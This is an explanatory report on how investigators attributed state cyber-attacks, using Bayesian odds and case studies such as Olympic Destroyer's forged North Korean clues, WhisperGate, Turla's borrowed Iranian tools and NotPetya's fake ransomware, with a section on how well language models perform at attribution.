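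They then find a module in the malware that had previously appeared only in A's tools. They estimate a 60 per cent chance of finding it if A is guilty, and 10 per cent if B or C is, since either could have copied it. The likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the clue would be if each suspect were guilty, is therefore 6:1:1. They also find programmers' notes in A's language, and put the chance of that at 80 per cent if A is guilty and 20 per cent if B or C is, a ratio of 4:1:1. To update the odds, they multiply each suspect's number in the odds by that suspect's number in each ratio.

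| | A | B | C | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clues | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| After the shared module | 30 | 3 | 2 | 86% |
| After the notes, treated as independent | 120 | 3 | 2 | 96% |
| After the notes, if they came with the module | 30 | 3 | 2 | 86% |

The second clue appears to move A's guilt from "highly likely" to "almost certain" on the British scale described earlier. But if the notes are inside the shared module, anyone who copied the module also copied the notes. Investigators would then be equally likely to find them whoever was guilty, so the notes add no evidence against A. The chance that A is innocent would still be 14 per cent, not the 4 per cent the investigators believe. If they found five such notes and counted each one separately, they would put the probability of A's guilt at 99.98 per cent, with no better evidence than the module alone.

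A clue that fits a suspect well can also be nearly worthless if it would fit most other suspects too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes how investigators linked the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign to APT29, a Russian group, partly because the intruders stayed hidden for months, as APT29 had done before. Most competent spies would try to do the same, so the likelihood ratio for this clue alone must be close to one. The similarities in the code were probably much stronger evidence.

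The calculation also assumes that the guilty party is on the list of suspects, because evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into its military networks through Abu Dhabi. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that investigators first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

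### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

Baliga and colleagues argue that Rid and Buchanan concentrate on the technical side of attribution and neglect strategy. This is slightly unfair, since Rid and Buchanan tell analysts to consider motives and the political situation. But they treat that situation mainly as a source of clues and say little about how attackers might exploit it.

In the example, suppose that A has recently attacked several other countries, so that investigators begin with odds of 10:3:2. After they find the shared module, the odds become 60:3:2. The probability that B did it is then about 5 per cent instead of 9 per cent, although the laboratory evidence is the same. B therefore has less to fear from retaliation, and may become more willing to attack. B does not need to plant a false clue, though doing so would help. This is a serious objection, because the suspects know that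 the investigators' starting odds depend on how every suspect has behaved, and better forensic work on each attack does not remove the problem.

### Does a bigger attack leave a clearer trail?

In *Tipping the Scales*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2015) argues that the culprit is more likely to be identified after a serious attack than after a minor one. The victim will put more effort into investigating, fewer attackers are capable of a serious attack, and a complicated operation gives them more opportunities to make mistakes. If he is right, the many small hacks that go unpunished are weak evidence of what would happen after a large one.

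The argument works well for a blackout but much less well for covert degradation, because a target's importance increases the effort to find the attacker only after the victim detects the sabotage. Rid and Buchanan note that an investigation may never properly begin if nobody perceives any damage. No victim is known to have investigated fast16, although nuclear-weapons simulations are among the most valuable targets.

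Having few suspects helps, even years after the attack. But the remaining suspects are also the states best able to hide, and Rid and Buchanan expect attribution to take longer when attackers are more sophisticated. Narrowing the list from fifty states to three would be a large improvement, but a government still could not retaliate against all three.

### How Stuxnet's authors became known

Once researchers had found it, Stuxnet fit Lindsay's argument fairly well. It did not behave like criminal software. Schneier noted that it stole no credit card details and made no threats, and cited estimates that eight to ten people had needed six months to write it. Many governments and some companies could afford that. The need to test it left far fewer suspects. Rid and Buchanan reason that the attackers must have needed IR-1 centrifuges to test it on, as well as detailed knowledge of the equipment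 at Natanz, which few governments could have obtained.

Other clues were weaker. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, thought Stuxnet felt like the work of Washington lawyers, because it checked its target carefully before doing damage. But those checks also helped it stay hidden, which any attacker would want.

| Date | What became public | Time since VirusBlokAda found the malware |
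|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2010 | Langner suspects a coalition of states, and limits the suspects to Israel, the United States, Germany and Russia | 150 days |
| 15 January 2011 | The New York Times reports that an Israeli test of the worm was crucial | 212 days |
| June 2012 | Sanger describes a joint American and Israeli operation | Almost 2 years |
| December 2026 | Neither government has officially acknowledged it | More than 16 years |

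Langner published the shortlist of four countries only 80 days after obtaining a copy of the code. It included both countries that later accounts named, but the other two were apparently innocent, and technical analysis offered no obvious way to rule them out. In March 2011, two months after the first New York Times report, Defense One's *Those behind Stuxnet attack may not be who we think they are* (2011) observed that articles had named China, Israel, Britain and the United States. It argued that all four could have built Stuxnet and disguised their part in it.

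The most detailed account of who did it came from anonymous officials who spoke to Sanger, and Iran could not have counted on officials talking to a newspaper. Iran may have had its own informants, so it could have privately attributed the attack earlier or later than any date in the table. The intervals are also longer when measured from the damage. The second group of cascades was already failing in November 2009, a year before Langner's shortlist and more than two and a half years before Sanger's account.

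### WhisperGate and the two Russian units

On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, a wiper called WhisperGate struck Ukrainian government computers. The attackers also made themselves look Polish in messages they left on government websites. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces how investigators came to blame a particular part of Russia's GRU.

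Within a week of the WhisperGate attack, CrowdStrike noted its resemblance to NotPetya, which was the work of Sandworm (GRU Unit 74455). ESET attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm, though with varying degrees of confidence. In April 2023, fifteen months after the attack, Microsoft attributed it to a separate group linked to the GRU. On 5 September 2024, 966 days after the attack, American prosecutors charged five members of GRU Unit 29155, which is better known for assassinations and physical sabotage. Security companies call this unit's hackers Ember Bear, among many other names.

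The technical evidence linking Ember Bear to WhisperGate varied in strength. Both WhisperGate and a known Ember Bear attack downloaded malware from Discord, a chat service that anyone can use. Investigators also found SaintBot, a tool associated with Ember Bear, in files connected with WhisperGate, which is a more distinctive link.

The disagreement mattered less for deterrence than for prosecution. The companies were choosing between two units of the same agency, and a government that wanted to punish Russia did not need to know which was guilty. Prosecutors had to identify both the unit and the individuals involved. They also charged a Russian civilian, but The Insider, an investigative news outlet, reported in 2025 that the man's father had carried out the GRU's campaigns. If that is right, the prosecutors identified the correct unit but charged the wrong civilian.

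Adamov and Carlsson then tested whether software could have identified Ember Bear. They trained eight standard classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, on data about the tools and methods of ten groups that they describe as Russian and state-sponsored. Five classifiers attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm and three to Ember Bear. Of those three, Naive Bayes gave Ember Bear the highest probability, 92 per cent. Naive Bayes treats features as independent, the same assumption that misled the investigators in the worked example. Its answer was correct here, but one success is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

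The percentages also look more like vote shares than probabilities. Every one is a multiple of 1/49, which suggests that each classifier sorted 49 pieces of evidence and that the percentages are each group's share. A score of 92 per cent would then mean that the classifier assigned 45 of the 49 pieces to that group, not that the group was 92 per cent likely to be guilty.

ChatGPT-4o did no better at first. It put Sandworm at 80 per cent and four other groups at between 55 and 70 per cent, a total of 330 per cent for a single attack. It moved Ember Bear to the top only after the researchers gave it reports about Ember Bear, which it treated as information linking the evidence to that group. Adamov and Carlsson conclude that such tools can be effective with the right context. Their results support a more modest claim, because an investigator in 2022 would not have known which reports to supply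 or which classifiers to trust.

### What automated tools can do

Language models have done better in broader tests. *AURA* (2025) reports that the best of four models identified the right group 63 per cent of the time, from more than 150 possibilities. Another of the four identified the right country 83 per cent of the time, and the right country was always among its top two answers. The scores are impressive for models released in 2024, and current models are much stronger. They also fit the WhisperGate case, where the country was easier to identify than the unit. A tool that identifies the wrong country one time in six is useful for suggesting leads, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing a target for retaliation.

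Researchers have since divided the job into smaller parts. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists tasks such as spotting reused servers, recognising planted evidence and explaining which evidence matters most. It scores the explanations by how closely their wording matches a reference answer, which is a poor test of whether the reasoning is sound. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found that language models can greatly reduce analysts' workload but still have trouble with complex reasoning, such as working out which known techniques an attacker used. One company already uses the project's tool in its daily work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents could query threat-intelligence databases themselves and write reports that assign malware to a known family.

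Rani and colleagues expect automation to make attribution faster, more consistent and less biased. The gain in speed is plausible, because people are slow at comparing code and servers with thousands of old cases. The WhisperGate test gives reason to doubt the gains in consistency and bias, because eight programs with the same data split between two answers. Researchers also need cases with known culprits to score these tools, so the tests over-represent attackers whom somebody has already identified. Comparison with old cases also reveals little about software built for a single operation. In such a case, an intercepted message or an informant is most likely to help, and a faster tool is useful only to a government that already has one of these sources.

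## False clues in the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

The saboteurs who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, planted false evidence in their malware to implicate North Korea. Researchers published proof of the forgery 27 days after the attack, but the United States and Britain did not formally blame Russia until day 983. The false clues fooled some private analysts and made it harder to prove publicly who was responsible, but they probably explain little of the long wait for an official accusation.

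### The evening of 9 February 2018

*United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), a US Department of Justice indictment, gives the most precise timeline. Prosecutors allege that on 4 December 2017, officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, better known as Sandworm, began preparing the attack. The next day, the International Olympic Committee banned Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of a state doping programme. By 21 December the officers had begun breaking into an IT company that supported the Games, and in late January they extracted passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers.

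At about 6:24 p.m. Korean time on 9 February, they uploaded the malware, which researchers later named Olympic Destroyer. At about 7:42 p.m., around the start of the opening ceremony, they launched its wiper across the company's network. Employees' laptops restarted unexpectedly and prompted them for a recovery key.

The Olympic website went offline, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. *Olympic Destroyer*, an analysis by Mercer and Rascagneres of Cisco's research team, Talos, reports that the organisers restored their systems within about 12 hours. On 11 February the organisers confirmed a cyberattack but would not discuss who was behind it. Detection had therefore taken at most two days, and nearly all the remaining work was identifying the attacker.

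### Three countries in five days

Mercer and Rascagneres published their analysis on 12 February and noted that NotPetya and BadRabbit had used some of the same techniques. On the same day, the Israeli company Intezer announced that it had found code shared with Chinese hacking groups. Two days later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported small similarities to the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean state group. Recorded Future accused no one and suggested that such a mixture might itself be a sign of a false flag.

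Other companies also had trouble interpreting the evidence. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a report on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, Microsoft's security team said the malware used an attack technique called EternalRomance, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later. CrowdStrike had seen the Russian group APT28, also called Fancy Bear or Sofacy, stealing passwords from sports organisations in late 2017, but the company's head of intelligence said no evidence connected the group to the Olympic attack.

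Later in February Cisco Talos went through the clues and found a problem with most of them:

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A file name resembling those in an earlier bank theft | North Korea | Researchers had already published the names |
| A wiper that erases only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | North Korea | Researchers had already published this too |
| 18.5 per cent of its code in common with a password-stealing tool of the group APT3 | China | The tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
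| A function for making encryption keys, previously seen only in malware of the group APT10 | China | None given, though Talos called it only a possible clue |
| Unused pieces of EternalBlue, an attack technique that NotPetya used | Russia | The code was public, and could be a planted clue or an abandoned feature |

Talos concluded that the contradictory evidence was not enough to identify the attacker without help from intelligence agencies. It also warned that if private researchers blamed the wrong country, the guilty country could cite their findings in its defence.

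### The copied Rich header

Microsoft's standard programming tools add a hidden record called a Rich header to the programs they build. It lists the tools that produced the program's parts, their versions, and how many parts each one produced. Most programmers never look at it. Investigators can use it to link programs, because two programs with identical lists probably came from the same team.

On 13 February Kaspersky noticed that the header in the Olympic wiper exactly matched one from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. No other file Kaspersky knew of, harmless or malicious, had the same header. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) says that the match and other similarities led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. A technical post on Securelist says instead that the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. Perhaps members of the team reacted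 differently.

There were other reasons to doubt that North Korea was responsible. The sister of North Korea's leader attended the opening ceremony, which would have been an odd event for North Korea to sabotage. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

The researchers then compared the header with the program itself. The header listed parts made with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, and none made with the 2010 version. But the wiper began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was released. As a further test, they built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools. Its header listed 58 parts written in the language C, all from the 2010 tools, while the wiper's header listed 11, all from the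 older tools. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware.

The attackers had also made a mistake. On the day of the attack, somebody in France, where one victim had its headquarters, uploaded another copy of the wiper. Its header appeared genuine, and it lacked the usual 60-minute delay before shutting down a computer. Its time stamp is 10:42 GMT, or 7:42 p.m. in Korea, the minute when the prosecutors say the officers launched the wiper. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header. That seems likely, although attackers can fake time stamps and the prosecutors may have taken the launch time from this file.

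Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March 2018. At its conference that day, the researcher Igor Soumenkov said he was completely confident that Lazarus was not responsible, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). Anyone with the two files can repeat the comparison, which might reassure readers who hesitate to trust a Russian company on this subject.

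### Disproving a clue, finding the operator and blaming a state

Kaspersky had shown that the clue was false, but Vitaly Kamluk, who later worked on fast16, told Dark Reading that its team could not identify the attackers. The team had traced a control server in Argentina to a Bulgarian reseller's customer, who connected through a commercial privacy service in Norway. Another lead ended at a small network in Kazakhstan. The attackers had used some of the same commercial services as APT28, but anyone could use those services.

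American intelligence seems to have identified the operator by then. In a Washington Post article reprinted as the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018), anonymous officials said that the GRU had hacked several hundred computers used at the Games and had tried to make North Korea look responsible, partly by using North Korean internet addresses. The article named the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technology, also known as Unit 74455. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reported the story on 25 February, so the Post published it no more than 16 days after the attack.

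The original article was more cautious than many headlines about it. It cited an intelligence report that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic-related computers in early February, and Western agencies said the GRU had deployed new malware on the opening day. But security experts told the newspaper it was unclear whether that access had caused the disruption at the ceremony. Kaspersky complained that such articles contained nothing anyone could verify and only spread rumours. This was a fair criticism of the public evidence, but the officials later proved right.

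Private researchers eventually reached the same conclusion by tracing the attackers' servers. Andy Greenberg described their work in WIRED on 17 October 2019 (date from NATO CCDCOE's legal case summary, *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*). Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, had linked the servers behind the Olympic phishing emails to a web domain that hackers used against American election boards in 2016. The Justice Department had already charged an officer of Unit 74455 over hacking related to that election. The Olympic indictment similarly alleges that one officer set up phishing accounts from infrastructure also used in the wiper attack.

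On 19 October 2020 the United States announced charges against six officers of the unit and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. According to the indictment, members of the conspiracy studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack so they could imitate it. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers credited private researchers with being the first to attribute the attack to Sandworm.

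Britain also accused the unit on the same day. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95 per cent or more. The statement says that the unit posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, whereas the indictment names only Lazarus. At least some of the Chinese clues could have been accidental, since free software explains the overlap with APT3. The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* noted that Russia has repeatedly denied such allegations.

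| What became public | Date | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers confirm a cyberattack | 11 February 2018 | 2 |
| Anonymous American officials blame the GRU | By 25 February 2018 | At most 16 |
| Kaspersky shows that the North Korean clue is a forgery | 8 March 2018 | 27 |
| WIRED describes the research linking the attack to Unit 74455 | 17 October 2019 | 615 |
| The United States announces charges, and Britain blames the GRU | 19 October 2020 | 983 |

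The officials' accusation came before Kaspersky published its proof, so American intelligence evidently did not need that proof to suspect Russia.

### What a clue is worth when anyone can copy it

The header looked like excellent evidence that North Korea was responsible, because two unrelated programs were very unlikely to have the same one by chance. But somebody else could have copied it, which takes little effort for a person who knows it exists and has a sample to copy from.

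The Bayesian method from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose investigators start by considering North Korea, Russia and China equally likely culprits. They think there is a 50 per cent chance of finding this header if North Korea is guilty. The table shows the effect of different assumptions about forgery. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that Russia or China, if guilty, would plant the header | Odds after finding it (North Korea : Russia : China) | Probability that North Korea did it |
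|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 : 1 : 1 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 50 : 1 : 1 | 96% |
| 10% | 5 : 1 : 1 | 71% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% |

If the chance of forgery is 50 per cent, the clue is worthless, even though the header matches no other malware. Investigators who considered only the chance of an accidental match would still be almost certain that North Korea was guilty.

Now suppose they discover the mismatch between the header and the program. North Korea could have planted a bad copy of its own fingerprint in the hope that somebody would expose it, a possibility that Kaspersky raised and thought unlikely. If the chance of planting such a copy is 0.5 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent each for Russia and China, the odds for the three countries become 1:20:20. North Korea's probability falls to about 2 per cent, while Russia and China each have about 49 per cent. Exposing the forgery nearly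 clears North Korea but doesn't help investigators choose between Russia and China. For that, they need different evidence, such as the servers that Matonis followed.

A clue also becomes less useful once attackers learn that investigators use it. Kamluk told reporters at the March conference that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. He was too pessimistic, since other researchers later identified the unit, but his worry was reasonable for evidence taken from code alone. Secret sources stay useful longer, but Talos pointed out that organisations with such sources may be the least willing to share what they know, for fear of exposing those sources.

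Planted clues are of little use unless somebody finds them. Olympic Destroyer did not erase its own files, which led Kaspersky to suspect that its makers wanted researchers to discover it. An attacker engaged in covert degradation would prefer that nobody find any code. Such an attacker might still plant a false clue, but the extra work would help only if the attempt to hide the sabotage had already failed.

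### TV5Monde and the borrowed Iranian tools

On 8 April 2015 hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts. They called themselves the "CyberCaliphate" and claimed to support Islamic State. The network took 24 hours to fully restore service, according to Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT supports active measures*. Its director-general later told the BBC that the network had been within hours of losing the whole station, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*.

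The hackers' disguise as the CyberCaliphate misled the French authorities at first, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015) reports that by 9 June, 62 days after the attack, judicial authorities were saying that the police had turned their attention to APT28. The Daily Dot cites FireEye's finding that the CyberCaliphate's website used the same server and registrar as APT28 and was in the same block of internet addresses.

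France officially blamed the GRU only in April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The false identity may explain much of the first two months of the delay, but French investigators already suspected the right group in June 2015, so it cannot explain most of the ten years.

Turla, the espionage group behind the RUAG break-in, used a disguise that was harder to expose by taking over the tools and servers of real Iranian hackers. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019), an advisory written with the NCSC, describes cases in which a computer linked to Iranian hackers appeared to install spying software on a victim's machine, and Turla's servers later connected to the same software. A victim who traced the break-in to Iran would have been right about who got in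 first. A check like Kaspersky's would have found nothing wrong because the Iranian traces were genuine, so investigators had to see who was using the software afterwards.

The campaign lasted 18 months and reached organisations in more than 35 countries, according to SC Media's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers*. Infoblox's *Turla APT Exploits Iranian APT Tools* (2019) quotes the agencies' judgement that the Iranians very likely did not know about it.

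Borrowed tools can also lead analysts to blame the borrower for the original owner's attacks. In January 2018, the NCSC reported that Turla was using two tools called Neuron and Nautilus. It did not announce that the tools probably came from Iran until October 2019, 21 months later. In the meantime, an analyst who treated them as a sign of Turla could have blamed Russia for an Iranian break-in. The tools were used for espionage, and there is no sign that any government retaliated against the wrong country as a result.

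### Did the disguises slow governments down?

The British statement lists other attacks by Unit 74455, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attack | Britain publicly blames the GRU | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian blackout, December 2015 | February 2020 | 4 years and 2 months |
| Ukrainian blackout, December 2016 | February 2020 | 3 years and 2 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
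| BadRabbit, October 2017 | October 2018 | 1 year |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | October 2020 | 2 years and 8 months |
| Georgian websites, October 2019 | February 2020 | About 4 months |

Britain took longer to blame Russia for each of the two blackouts than for the Olympics attack, although neither blackout is known for an elaborate attempt to frame another country. It blamed Russia for NotPetya within eight months, even though that attack was disguised as ransomware. Six attacks by one unit cannot show how much time a false flag adds, but they do not support the idea that forged clues determined when Britain made its accusations.

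On the available evidence, false flags have mainly delayed public proof and made it less clear. There is no public evidence that any government blamed North Korea for the Olympic attack. France is the clearest case of a government misled by a false identity, and its error seems to have lasted about two months at most. The attempt to pin the Olympic attack on North Korea eventually failed, as Demers said, but Dark Reading reported that the forgery initially fooled several experts. For months, the public had little besides the word of anonymous officials to connect the attack with Russia.

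But the record of false flags, like the record of covert sabotage, omits the complete successes, because a false flag that nobody saw through would be recorded as an attack by the country it framed.

Even a short delay could also matter to a government that felt it had to respond within days. South Korea might have had useful intelligence of its own, but it relied partly on allies. An American official told the Washington Post that the hacking was "essentially a Korean problem" and that the United States would help as requested. In the first week, a victim without such help would have had only the code as evidence, and private companies were finding signs of three different countries in it.

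## NotPetya's ransomware disguise and the months to a joint accusation

The GRU's Unit 74455 disguised NotPetya as criminal ransomware less than eight months before the unit posed as North Korean hackers at the Olympics. The malware destroyed data around the world while showing victims a ransom demand. A researcher publicly doubted the demand about 12 hours after the first infections, and Ukraine's security service blamed Russia on day 4. Britain and the United States blamed Russia on day 233, although the CIA had reportedly reached the same conclusion by the previous November.

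### An accounting program as the way in

Ukrainian companies use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to deal with the tax authorities. According to Cisco Talos, about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses had it. Attackers broke into the program's developer and hid a backdoor (code that gives outsiders secret control of a computer) in at least three updates, which ESET (2017) dates to 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The backdoor collected the official registration number of every organisation that used the program, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It sent the numbers to M.E.Doc's own update server, where the traffic looked like a routine check for updates.

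On 27 June somebody logged in to that server with a stolen administrator's password and redirected its traffic to a rented machine. Cisco Talos, which examined the server's logs with the company's help, found that the redirection lasted from 09:12 UTC, just after noon in Kyiv, to 12:31 UTC. It saw no new organisations infected outside those hours. The attackers then restored the server's settings, and somebody wiped the rented machine that evening.

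Inside an organisation, NotPetya spread between computers using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. The passwords let it infect even fully updated computers. It did not search the internet for new victims, so it reached companies abroad mainly through their connections to Ukrainian branches and partners. The head of Germany's cyber security agency said every known German case had begun at a Ukrainian subsidiary, according to Reuters' *Police Suggest Petya Ransomware Attack Was a Distraction* (2017).

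*Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021) reports that NotPetya affected about 49,000 systems in 65 countries and caused around $10 billion in total damage. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company TNT Express each estimated their losses at more than $300 million. Maersk reopened all but one of its terminals within a week, according to The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor*, though some companies needed several weeks to restore their systems.

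### What the victims knew on the first day

Maersk announced the same day that a cyberattack had taken down its systems at several sites, and the Russian oil company Rosneft reported a "powerful hacker attack", according to Krebs on Security (2017). These victims detected the attack within hours because a ransom note makes it obvious that somebody has damaged the computers deliberately. The disguise concealed only who the attackers were and what they wanted, whereas covert degradation also conceals that an attack has happened.

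At first, the disguise seems to have fooled officials too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a "global ransomware incident" that day, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *It's happening again* (2017).

Nobody was sure how the malware had arrived, either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Wide-scale Petya variant ransomware attack noted* (2017) mentioned theories ranging from email to a Windows flaw, none of them confirmed. Ukraine's cyber police pointed to M.E.Doc on the first day, but the company denied being the source, according to Snopes (2017). The email theory was reasonable because some of the earliest infected computers also had unrelated malware that had apparently come by email. Cisco Talos ruled out email only after careful research.

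An attack 40 days before NotPetya could have exposed the backdoor. On 18 May, three days after the second tampered update, ransomware called XData began to spread, mostly in Ukraine. ESET (2017) saw that it appeared on computers right after M.E.Doc ran. But the outbreak was small, so ESET assumed that the attackers had tricked individual users, perhaps through M.E.Doc's built-in messaging system. It later admitted this was a mistake. There was little pressure to check the updates, because the attackers published the keys for recovering the files and the episode got little attention.

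### A ransom that bought nothing

NotPetya contained some code from Petya, ransomware that criminals had used since 2016. It displayed a fake disk-repair message while it encrypted the disk, then a demand for $300 in bitcoin. WannaCry ransomware had spread around the world the month before, so many people were ready to believe this was another such outbreak.

The system for collecting ransom was suspiciously poor. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, noted that every victim received the same bitcoin address, while most ransomware creates a new one for each. The note also told victims to write to an email address, which its provider in Berlin quickly blocked. Weaver had "at least moderate confidence" that this was a deliberately destructive attack, or perhaps a test, disguised as ransomware. Krebs published his remarks at 5:06 p.m. Eastern time on 27 June, just under 12 hours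 after the first infections. They seem to be the earliest dated public statement that the ransom was a pretence.

The next day, two analyses explained what the malware did to disks. Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, showed that the original Petya kept a recoverable copy of the parts of the disk it changed, whereas NotPetya overwrote 18 blocks without saving them. Suiche acknowledged that those blocks contain nothing important on most computers, which makes the overwriting weaker evidence that NotPetya was a wiper.

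A few hours later, Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* gave a better reason. Ransomware of this type shows each victim an identification code to send to the attackers. In the original Petya, the code contained the information the attackers needed to recover the victim's key. NotPetya's code was random, so it contained no such information. A reader objected that the attackers could have kept a list matching each code to a key. ESET's analysis largely answers this objection. It found that the key contained characters the ransom screen did not accept, so even a victim who had the right key could not have entered it.

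Paying the ransom therefore could not restore an encrypted disk. The attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*. That was roughly a millionth of the estimated damage.

Careless criminals could also have written broken ransomware, and the attackers tried to keep up the impression that they were criminals. Wapack Labs (2017) reported that they moved the bitcoin, contacted the public and apparently decrypted one short file. This does not contradict Kaspersky's finding, because NotPetya encrypted individual files separately from the disk, and Suiche found that the text file it left for victims contained a real key, unlike the ransom screen. The attackers may have been able to recover a few files, but this did not help companies whose computers would not start.

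Suiche thought the ransom note was meant to make the media write about mysterious criminals instead of a state. If so, it worked only briefly. By 29 June a senior Ukrainian police official was calling the demand a likely smokescreen, and the leading security companies had the same working theory.

### From a familiar group to the Russian state

Ukrainian politicians blamed Russia on the first day. On 30 June, analysts at ESET attributed the attack to a group they called TeleBots, which had links to the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout. They had found signs that one of the group's backdoors had also reached victims through M.E.Doc's update server. NotPetya's list of file types to encrypt closely resembled the list in a wiper that TeleBots had used in December 2016.

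The ransom note gave analysts who knew the history of attacks in Ukraine another reason to suspect sabotage. In that earlier campaign, TeleBots had added a ransom demand for 222 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000, to its wiper. Cisco Talos had also seen attackers in Ukraine switch to ransomware earlier in 2017 after it blocked their wiper.

On 1 July Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian special services were involved, according to Reuters' *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017). The SBU cited data showing that the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's financial, transport and energy systems in December 2016. Some of the data came from antivirus companies, so the SBU was not a fully independent check on ESET. The agency linked the hackers to the Russian state largely by relying on its existing view that Russia was behind the earlier attacks.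 That view was right, but a foreign government could not have verified it from the SBU's statement.

Some researchers doubted that Russia was responsible, because NotPetya had also infected Rosneft and, according to Reuters' sources, the state gas company Gazprom. According to ESET, the attackers had underestimated how far the malware would spread. This is plausible, because the malware could reach any company connected to an infected network in Ukraine. Bendiek and Schulze consider it unclear whether the attackers intended the worldwide damage. But a state that loses control of its malware can easily harm its own companies, so the Russian victims were weak evidence that Russia was innocent.

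Bendiek and Schulze also explain why the technical evidence was not enough to identify a Russian agency. In 2017 outsiders did not know whether TeleBots, Sandworm and the group behind the blackout were the same, or how they were tied to the Russian state. ESET did not publish stronger evidence linking TeleBots to the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid until October 2018, eight months after the British and American accusations. The two governments probably relied on secret intelligence to identify the GRU.

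### Finding out and agreeing to say so

| Date | What happened | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2017 | Weaver suspects that the ransom demand is a disguise | 0 |
| 28 June 2017 | Suiche and Kaspersky explain why NotPetya is a wiper | 1 |
| 30 June 2017 | ESET links it to TeleBots | 3 |
| 1 July 2017 | Ukraine's SBU blames Russian special services | 4 |
| November 2017 | The CIA reportedly concludes that the GRU was responsible | 127 to 156 |
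| 15 February 2018 | Britain blames the Russian military, and the United States follows within hours | 233 |
| 16 February 2018 | Australia's statement joins the accusation | 234 |
| 15 March 2018 | The United States imposes sanctions on the GRU | 261 |
| June 2018 | The United States imposes further sanctions | About a year |
| 30 July 2020 | The EU imposes sanctions | 1,129 |
| 19 October 2020 | The United States announces charges against six GRU officers | 1,210 |

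The Washington Post made the CIA's conclusion public in January 2018. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, repeated the Post's report that the CIA had reached it in November with "high confidence". TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency* adds that the CIA named the Main Centre for Special Technology, the unit later accused of the Olympic attack. CyberScoop's *U.S. and U.K. blame Russia for infamous ‘NotPetya’ cyberattacks* dates the assessment to December, but it relied on the Post too, so the date may just be an error.

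If the November date is right, the CIA took at most four to five months to reach high confidence, and another 77 to 106 days passed before the United States commented officially. If the December date is right, the second interval was 46 to 76 days. Neither interval can be cleanly attributed to investigation or politics, because CIA analysts may have reached their conclusion well before writing the classified reports, and officials may have wanted more evidence afterwards. No leak shows when Britain, which made its accusation first, privately reached its own conclusion.

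Some of the remaining time probably went on coordination. *Cyber Week in Review* (Segal, 2018) reported that by 16 February Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark had joined Britain and the United States in making the accusation. Six governments are unlikely to have done so within about a day by coincidence. The Australian Government (2018) said it had relied on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with the Americans and British. None of these governments has published when the consultations started, so it is unclear whether they took days or months.

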